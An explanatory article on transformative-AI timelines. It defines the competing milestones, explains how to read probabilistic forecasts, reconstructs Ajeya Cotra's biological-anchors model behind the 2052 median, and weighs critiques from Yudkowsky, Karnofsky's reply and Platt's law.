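# Timelines to transformative AI: the 2052 estimate, how such dates are produced, and how they are used

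## What is transformative AI, and what does a date for it mean?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers and funders have been trying for about a decade to estimate when it might arrive, since the answer affects what is worth preparing for now. These estimates are called timelines. The best-known one dates from 2020, when Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) circulated a long report that compared the computation needed to train such a system with quantities from biology. Her median date was 2052. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, she described her numbers as "very much in flux". *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the 2050s no longer seem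 plausible and that most of the dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

A date for transformative AI is only as clear as the event it refers to, and people in the field use the same few terms for quite different events.

### Karnofsky's definition and Cotra's

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out what Open Philanthropy meant by the term. His rough definition is AI that sets off a change in civilisation on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

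- It could do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

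Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Readers tend to take "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intends. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the first Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and more than they did with the second and third industrial revolutions. According to *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers still apply the term to change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, which is a much lower bar.

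Cotra needed a definition she could quantify. Her report concerns a "transformative model", which the research organisation Epoch AI describes in a 2022 summary as a single AI model that, with many copies running, would alter the course of the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, her colleague Tom Davidson gives her economic definition as AI that makes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by about 20–30% a year. That is roughly ten times the present rate. Growth of 25% a year would double the world economy in a little over three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

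The factor of ten has a precedent in the Industrial Revolution. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Besiroglu puts the acceleration that came with it at about tenfold, perhaps slightly more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets a threshold that can be checked statistically, requiring world product in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, after inflation. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a war halved world output and it grew by 50% the next year, it would still be at only 75% of its old peak.

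A growth test is easier to score than a historical comparison, but it is narrower, because AI surveillance could remake politics everywhere without raising output by a quarter each year. The choice of definition probably doesn't matter much for the 2052 figure. Epoch AI suspects Cotra would have used the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition.

### Other targets: from the automated coder to full automation

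Many forecasts that people quote in arguments about TAI are about something else, namely a level of ability.

The least demanding of the common milestones is the *automated coder*, which covers only one occupation. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this milestone in its models. A company has reached it when the company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

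*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but nearly every author defines it differently, so a date for AGI is nearly useless without the definition behind it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also surveys other definitions. One, from Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard in ten areas of cognition, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Another requires the system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

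*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. In recent surveys it means that unaided machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that does the job better but costs more than a human worker therefore doesn't qualify. In a survey published in 2014, Müller and Bostrom used HLMI in an older and much weaker sense, closer to AGI, to mean a system that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person.

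*Full automation of labor* (FAOL), from the same recent surveys, is the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. In principle this is barely harder than HLMI, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, yet researchers answering a single survey gave median dates for the two that were 69 years apart. An occupation is automatable once machines could do the job, even if people still hold it for years afterward, so FAOL does not require economic deployment, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring both deployment and capability.

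The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* notes that AGI and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond people in virtually every domain) refer to what a system can do, while TAI refers to what happens as a result, so TAI has no fixed place on this ladder. Karnofsky intended it as the less restrictive term. His example is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while remaining poor at other things. His later essay *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) concentrates on this route, through AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. TAI could therefore come before AGI, or well after it if a company had AGI in its data centre but little changed outside for some years.

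### Capability, deployment, transformation

That last case is why it helps to ask which of three events a date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between them. A *capability exists* once any system has it, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people use it widely, in products and in their work. *Transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, security or geopolitics become large enough to measure.

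A technology's economic effects can come long after people start using it. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI's effects will take as long. A sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself. Still, they point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

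A shortage of computers can delay the second event after the first, even if nobody is slow to adopt the AI. Davidson's later study of AI takeoff, published by Coefficient Giving, distinguishes AI that "could readily perform" a set of tasks from AI that automates them. Automation in his sense also requires enough computers to run a copy for every person the AI would replace.

The definitions of TAI are inconsistent about whether it requires an actual transformation or only a capability. Karnofsky's rough definition is about transformation, but two of the three routes in his detailed version need only a capability. Muehlhauser says in a footnote that he and his colleagues did not necessarily expect the full impact to be felt within the period they forecast, but thought there was a decent chance it would be more or less "locked in" by then. If so, the year in which the impact was locked in might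 seem fairly ordinary to people living through it.

Cotra's date refers to something earlier still. According to Epoch AI's summary, she asks when the computation needed to train a transformative model might become attainable for an AI project. Strictly, 2052 is the median year for that computation becoming affordable. Someone would then have to train the model, which Karnofsky notes takes researchers, experiments and a workable way of giving the model a huge number of tries at the task.

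### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than naming one. The distribution usually has a long tail on the right, because TAI cannot arrive before today but could take a century. Here is an invented forecast dated the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance of TAI arriving in each year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% |
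| 2028 | 4% | 6% |
| 2029 | 6% | 12% |
| 2030 | 8% | 20% |
| 2031 | 7% | 27% |
| 2032 | 6% | 33% |
| 2033 | 5% | 38% |
| 2034–2036 | 4% | 50% |
| 2037–2046 | 2% | 70% |
| 2047–2066 | 1% | 90% |
| 2067–2106 | 0.25% | 100% |

The right-hand column is the *cumulative probability*. The *mode*, the most likely year, is 2030. The *median*, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2036. The *mean*, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2044. The *80% interval* leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability and runs from 2029 to 2066.

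All three years are accurate summaries of the forecast, but each is misleading on its own. Someone who hears only "2030" will probably treat it as the expected date, although the forecaster gives an 80% chance that TAI won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median, 2036, is safer, but a second forecaster who was nearly certain of 2034–2038 could report the same median, and she would prepare for a very different decade. Someone who hears only the mean, 2044, might relax for fifteen years, although there is about a two-in-three chance that TAI will arrive by the end of 2044. The mean is also sensitive to the tail. If the last 10% of the probability were spread over a hundred years instead of forty, the mean would move to 2047, while the mode and median would stay the same.

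If a forecaster allows any chance that TAI never comes, the forecast has no mean date. Cotra's result is similar. Epoch AI gives it as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with the 10% mark at 2031, the median at 2052 and the 90% mark somewhere after 2100. More than a fifth of the probability has no year attached, so an average can't be calculated. The lower end deserves as much notice as the median, because the forecast that people remember as "2052" included a one in ten chance of TAI by 2031.

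Medians also drift as time passes. Suppose 2030 ends without TAI and the invented forecaster has learned nothing else. She strikes out the 20% that she had placed on 2027–2030 and scales up the rest, and her median moves from 2036 to 2041. Critics may say that the date keeps receding, and they will be correct, but she has made no error and has not changed her mind about anything. (A median that recedes by more than this kind of arithmetic allows is another matter.)

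Many forecasts also assume, whether or not they say so, that no major disruption will slow AI development. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's report leaves out external events that could hamper development, and Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement. Such an assumption can make the median several years earlier. Suppose the invented forecast holds only if there is no war, treaty or investment crash, and there is a one in five chance of a disruption that would delay TAI until after 2050. The chance of TAI by 2036 then falls from 50% to 40%, and the median moves to 2043. Other forecasts count only the cases in which the event happens before some cut-off, such as 2100, which also makes the median earlier.

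### FLOP and orders of magnitude

Cotra's forecast and many of those that followed it start from computation, which is measured in *FLOP*. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, which is the number of operations per second. An AI model learns its task in *training*, which Karnofsky describes as a massive amount of trial and error in which the model makes a guess, receives the right answer, and slightly adjusts its internal wiring, millions of times over. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used in training. Epoch AI puts the training compute of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25 followed by 23 zeros.

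People compare numbers this large in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, so three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000. Between 2010 and Epoch AI's 2022 summary, the computation used in training grew about ten-billionfold, or ten orders of magnitude. Cotra's most demanding biological comparison, all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, some 17 orders of magnitude more than PaLM's training used.

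The growth rate of affordable compute determines how many years an order of magnitude takes. If affordable compute doubles every year, it grows by an order of magnitude about every 3.3 years, so a target seven orders of magnitude away is about 23 years off. If it quadruples every year, the same target is less than 12 years off.

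## Where does the date 2052 come from?

The year 2052 is Cotra's median estimate for when an AI project could afford to train a transformative model. She considered only one route, training a very large neural network with methods much like those of 2020. Epoch AI calls this an unusually brute-force approach. If researchers find a cheaper route, transformative AI comes sooner, so the date is a kind of soft upper bound.

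Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model if researchers had only the algorithms of 2020 and a few years to design the training run. Nobody had built such a model, so she compared it with the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and how quickly cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would increase the computation a project could buy. Her probability of TAI by a given year is the probability that a project could afford the required computation by then. She gave most of her attention to the brain comparison and, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and budgets.

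### The lifetime and evolution anchors

Because it isn't obvious what counts as the computation used to "train" a human brain, Cotra worked with six answers, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Two of them count the computation directly.

The *lifetime anchor* is the amount of computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what the laboratory DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its 2019 system for playing the video game StarCraft.

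Cotra thought the raw figure much too low. AI systems already learned from far more experience than any person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also give babies some grasp of faces, objects and language from birth. And human technology usually costs more to make than its natural counterpart. A brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, found manufacturing costs typically 1,000 to 100,000 times higher. Cotra settled, "somewhat arbitrarily", on multiplying the raw figure by 1,000, which gives 10²⁷ FLOP.

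Cotra then adjusted the estimates on economic grounds. AlphaStar's training cost around $1 million, and several companies could have paid hundreds of times more. If so little computation were enough for a transformative model, one of them would probably have trained it already, or AI would at least have been earning much more money. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values between there and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor described below and hardly changed the other anchors. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%.

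The *evolution anchor* is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, which Cotra dated to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She guessed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ of these ancestors were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

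She believed that researchers could do better than evolution, because animal populations are much larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution, so it should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She still left the median at 10⁴¹, partly because she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She had also not counted any computation by the precursors of true neurons, and she treated this omission as roughly offsetting the advantage she expected researchers to have. She gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

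### The neural-network anchors

The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and most of Cotra's probability lies between them. The three *neural-network anchors* carry 65% of it. They start from the computation a brain does in one second, and use the way existing AI systems learn to estimate how much training a network of similar power would need. The formula is:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points**

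A *subjective second* is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read about three or four words per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. Cotra's central guess was that a transformative model would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She chose ten times her figure for the brain because she judged 2020 architectures to be somewhat less efficient than nature's.

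The number of data points depends on the number of *parameters*, the values a network adjusts during training. Networks of the time typically performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they processed. Cotra thought that processing between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second would be enough to match the speed of human speech, reading and reactions. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose a value of about 30, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

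Bigger networks need more data, though not quite in proportion. In a worked example, Cotra calculates the data requirement by multiplying 1,700 by the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. Under that rule, doubling the parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%.

The *effective horizon length* is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better. When a model learns to predict the next word, the answer comes almost at once. When it learns to run a company, the answer might take years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three bands, each covering a factor of 1,000:

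- short, from 1 second to about 17 minutes;
- medium, from 17 minutes to about 12 days;
- long, from 12 days to about 32 years.

For the medium band, the central values are:

- 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second;
- a horizon of about 32,000 seconds, or 8.8 hours;
- 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, which is roughly two per parameter.

They multiply to about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. At that scale the model would go through some 650 billion years of subjective experience.

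Cotra's own median for the medium-horizon anchor is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The sevenfold gap may arise because she combined whole probability distributions, and when some of these are lopsided, the median of the result needn't equal the product of the central values. The gap matters less than it would in most subjects because her estimates vary so widely. Her medians for the short and long bands are 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, which differ by a factor of ten million, mostly because of the horizon.

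### How long is the horizon?

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently AI systems learn. Professional StarCraft and Dota 2 players train for a few years, while AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI Five needed 7,000 of Dota 2. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, since it would either do arbitrary jobs or make rapid progress in unfamiliar areas of research. The standard training method, which adjusts all the parameters slightly after each batch of examples, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades. She therefore expected researchers to train models for the ability to learn, an approach called *meta-learning*. Evolution probably selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years. If it takes a generation to find out which of two animals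 learns better, it might take about as long to find out which of two models does.

A long horizon may be avoidable, however, and she listed several ways this could happen:

- People can reward a model for steps that they expect to pay off later, much as adults praise children for doing homework.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then learn to imitate the result. DeepMind's Go-playing systems improved in roughly this way.
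- Skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any in its training.
- Some long-range behaviour may be simple enough to need very few examples. OpenAI Five trained with a horizon of about two minutes for games that last about twenty, and won largely through excellent short-range tactics.
- Parts of law, medicine, security and venture capital consist of separate cases that take hours or days.

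Much then depends on the mix of short and long experience that a model needs. Cotra tried a simple version in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest-range skills, the same fraction of the rest goes to skills with a range ten times longer, and so on. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and about 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody in 2020 had a good way to tell which was closer to the truth, and Cotra reported that differing intuitions about this seemed to drive much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

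Cotra looked for some evidence. In 2020 no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. If doing so takes a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million. Unsurprisingly, nobody had spent that much on teaching a computer to learn video games. The poor record of meta-learning is therefore compatible with Cotra's account, but it is equally compatible with a more basic flaw in the training methods.

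### The genome anchor and the weights

The *genome anchor* uses the same formula, with a long horizon and far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes, which are compact instructions for building brains, rather than through every possible brain. Cotra therefore set the number of parameters to about 750 million, the number of bytes of information in the human genome. She set the horizon to between 1 and 32 years. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

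She was sceptical that researchers could soon design a network like this. It would have to do millions of operations per parameter at each step, while existing networks do at most about a hundred, and anyone who knew how to do that would already have used it to save money. The video-game example is another reason for doubt, because training a network with as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes would have cost only two or three million dollars, yet nobody had succeeded. She found the genome more plausible as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training needs to be long-range, and gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

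To set the other weights, Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default" that erred on the cautious side because it allows for no shortcuts. She thought there was an 80% chance that this amount of computation or less would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the largest share of that 80% because she expected some shortcuts to work, but not well enough to cut the horizon from months to minutes. She gave the short horizon as much as 20% because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation needed for training.

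| Anchor | What Cotra based it on | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-like power, seconds to minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like power, one parameter per byte of genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-like power, minutes to days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
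| Long-horizon network | Brain-like power, weeks to years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

(Epoch AI's summary has 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, along with slightly different medians. Cotra had warned that she might edit the draft substantially, so the two may reflect different versions.)

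The last row gives a 10% probability that all six anchors are too low. Cotra could see a case for 25% but not for 50% or more. Machine learning had already matched some abilities that evolution took vastly more computation to produce, such as recognising objects. A training run on the scale of evolution would also be nearly twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020, and she doubted that even experts could say with confidence what it would fail to achieve. When calculating dates, she assumed that TAI doesn't arrive this century in these cases.

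Each anchor is a broad distribution around its median, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. If the weights are added from the top of the table down, the total passes 50% in the medium-horizon row, so a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP can reasonably represent the whole distribution when working out a date.

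### When does 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP become affordable?

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost about $300 quadrillion, more than 3,000 times the world's economic output that year. Three trends have to close this gap.

**Hardware prices.** Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, with a dollar buying 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that progress levels off after about six orders of magnitude. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* points out that she considered her price forecasts pretty unreliable after 2040, which is before her median date.

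She expected companies to increase spending on training runs quickly until 2025, when the most expensive run would cost $1 billion, and more slowly afterwards, with the cost doubling every two years. She capped the cost at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows by 3% a year, the cost reaches the cap in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion in 2020 dollars.

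Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which researchers needed 44 times less computation in 2019 to match the performance of a leading system from 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor. She also limited the total gain, with a lower limit for anchors that require less computation. For the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement halves every two years and can fall by a factor of 1,000 at most.

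With these inputs, the training run for the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2044. In 2025 the largest project can spend $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040 its budget has grown to about $180 billion and each dollar buys 64 times as much, for a total of about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 3 × 10³¹, the lowest Cotra allowed, but the project is still short by a factor of six. Spending reaches its cap in 2042, and hardware keeps getting cheaper, which closes the remaining gap about two years later.

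Without any algorithmic progress, the same run would not become affordable until about 2066. If the formula's central values are right and the training takes 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, it becomes affordable in about 2050. So changing an input that nobody could measure by a factor of seven moves the date by about six years.

Doing the same for each anchor gives the following years:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest possible fall | Median requirement becomes affordable |
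|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | About 2028 |
| Short-horizon network | 3 years | 100-fold | About 2036 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | About 2042 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2 years | 1,000-fold | About 2044 |
| Long-horizon network | 2 years | 10,000-fold | About 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | About 2078 |

These years are approximate, and probably somewhat early, because the calculation assumes that every trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit. They also depend heavily on the trends assumed. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* extrapolated the computation used in the largest training runs to 10³²·⁴ FLOP in 2040 and 10³⁵·³ in 2050, not counting algorithmic progress. On that path, training runs would reach 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 2047, almost twenty years earlier than on Cotra's prices and budgets alone. However, the paper's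 range for 2050 covers seven orders of magnitude.

### From the anchors to 2052

The medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in about 2044, eight years before Cotra's median of 2052. Most of the gap comes from the width of the distributions. In 2044 a project can afford only the lower half of the medium-horizon estimates, so that anchor adds about 15 of its 30 percentage points to the chance of TAI. The genome anchor adds a little over half of its 10. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors add most of their combined 25, while the long-horizon and evolution anchors add only a few points. The total is between 40 and 50 percent, so the median falls later than 2044.

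The last few points take years to accumulate because affordable computation grows more slowly once spending reaches its cap. Until about 2042, it increases tenfold roughly every 3.7 years. After that, budgets grow no faster than the economy, and a tenfold increase takes about 7.5 years.

Cotra's full calculation produces the forecast already described, from 10% by 2031 to about 78% by 2100. The probability in the early years probably comes mainly from the lifetime anchor and the lower end of the short-horizon anchor. Of the remaining 22%, 10 points are the probability she assigned to all the anchors being too low. The other 12 or so cover cases where one of the anchors is right but training is still too expensive in 2100.

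People quote both 2052 and 2050 for Cotra's forecast, but the difference is only rounding. According to Epoch AI, Cotra adopted 2050 as her median because a round number seems less precise. The model gives a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and two years is small compared with the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

Cotra also prepared an aggressive and a conservative forecast alongside her best guess. Their medians were about 2040 and 2090. Fifty years therefore separate two sets of inputs that she considered worth publishing. Horizon length could account for a good deal of such a gap by itself, since the short-horizon median becomes affordable in about 2036 and the long-horizon one in about 2063. (The aggressive 2040 is separate from the 2040 that Cotra adopted as her own median in August 2022.)

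According to Epoch AI, she also thought the curve's probabilities were too high for the early years. Regulation or another unforeseen bottleneck could delay a project, and in the 2020s there would be little time to overcome such obstacles.

Cotra thought the model's probabilities for the later years were too low, because given several decades, researchers would probably find ways to TAI that don't rely on scaling up the algorithms of 2020. The model also keeps the weights on the anchors fixed, although she expected the techniques for shortening horizons to improve with practice. She thought it more plausible that researchers would get the horizon down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time.

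## Was the method behind 2052 sound?

A reader who disagrees with Cotra about a horizon or a hardware price can change that input and get a different year, but some of her critics argued that the calculation was a mistake whatever the inputs.

### Are brains any guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and was among the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, published the best-known attack on the method in December 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a long imaginary dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and with a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy. He claims that AI will use computation so differently from a brain that figures from biology can't narrow down the date. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that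 brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people understand so little about it.

In his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a usable graph of only the first. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could tell when the danger would become urgent without knowing the IQ needed today.

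His main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used the retina to estimate that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but strong AI, the older name for AGI, did not follow. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

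In hindsight, Moravec's error seems to be that he counted the computation needed to run a mind and left out the much larger amount needed to train one, which Cotra included. Yudkowsky has a good explanation for the omission. In 1988 a programmer wrote a search algorithm for chess and ran it, so there was no huge training phase to count. Using millions of times more computation to train a system than to run it became normal only with deep learning, about twenty years later. Moravec couldn't have fixed his estimate by being more careful, and a forecaster in 2020 might be in the same position with whatever method comes next.

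As a record of failure, though, this is thin. In the comments under the essay, Paul Christiano pointed out that Moravec had expected a brain's worth of computing power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030, and read him as forecasting AI somewhere between the two. Another reader found a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. On that reading the forecast hasn't failed yet. Kurzweil's 2023 is likewise a date for cheap hardware. Christiano also objected that it means little to say a method never works without naming one that does better. (Yudkowsky admits that his own record is no help here. In 1999, as a teenager, he forecast a self-improving AI by 2020, and he once wore a T-shirt that said "Singularity 2005".)

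Holden Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky within the month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said he would take a comparison based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if it had begun to match insects at about the power an insect uses. He thought comparisons based on computation came much closer to meeting conditions like these. He also thought human researchers could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. If so, the evolution anchor is relevant as a high estimate, even if it is a poor central one.

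Much of this depends on how far computation can substitute for knowledge. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022) reports chess experiments, commissioned by Christiano, that compared Fritz, the 1995 computer champion, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have let the 1995 winner use about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of much more than 1,000, which makes hardware look more important. But the old program can't reach the 2015 standard of play on any realistic amount of hardware, and by that test algorithms matter more. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm improves with extra computation over a certain range and then stalls, so new algorithms are needed to make use of extra hardware.

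This is a problem for anyone who describes algorithmic progress with a single annual rate, as Cotra did. Yudkowsky calculated that at roughly her rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, 2006 methods given 50 times the computation could have matched any AI of 2021, which is very hard to believe. Cotra replied that she was assuming a strong team with an enormous budget and several years to design the training run, so her measure includes things the team would work out along the way. That makes the claim more plausible but much harder to check.

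Yudkowsky also made two guesses in his essay that can now be checked. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall at about the level he expected of GPT-4. AI in general has not stalled, but this isn't a clean test of his guess, because developers have since added other kinds of training and let models reason at length before answering. He also doubted that "mixture-of-experts", a way of building a large network out of smaller specialised parts, would prove useful, but developers now use it widely. Its success supports his general point, because he had offered it only as an example of the sort of shortcut that would make Cotra's figures too high.

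### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of how far away 2052 was. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always expect strong AI about thirty years after they make the forecast. Yudkowsky suggested that Cotra's adjustable inputs had let her reach that same answer with a more complicated method.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected event | Expected year | Years ahead |
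|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Strong AI, on Yudkowsky's reading | 2010 | 22 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Self-improving AI | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | A $1,000 computer that matches a brain | 2023 | 22 |
| Cotra | 2020 | TAI | 2052 | 32 |

Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, knew about Platt's law and may have chosen thirty years as a joke. In the same speech he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

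A few famous forecasts aren't enough to establish Platt's law. Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line across a chart of a larger set, collected by the research group AI Impacts, and thought the law held up fairly well for a half-joking claim. Karnofsky disagreed, because he expected a fitted trend to put a forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years ahead. Barnett then ran the regression and found that Karnofsky was right. Leaving out forecasts for years after 2100 made the law look tolerable again, with a median of 25 years ahead, but Barnett himself called that exclusion arbitrary. Alexander tested a weaker version, in which the average expected date recedes by about a year each year. He found it roughly true for the period since 1960 as a whole, but not obviously true after 1980.

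Even a clear pattern would be hard to use against Cotra. If TAI arrives between 2025 and 2040, which is roughly what Karnofsky took Yudkowsky to expect, then "a few decades" was a good answer in 1988. Karnofsky said that Moravec's forecast would look impressive in that case, even if it is read as predicting 2010–2020. Also, not everyone who used Cotra's report ended up thirty years out. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

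Cotra later revised her median to 2040, which was then only 18 years away. If she had been placing the date the same distance ahead out of habit, the new median would have fallen in the 2050s again.

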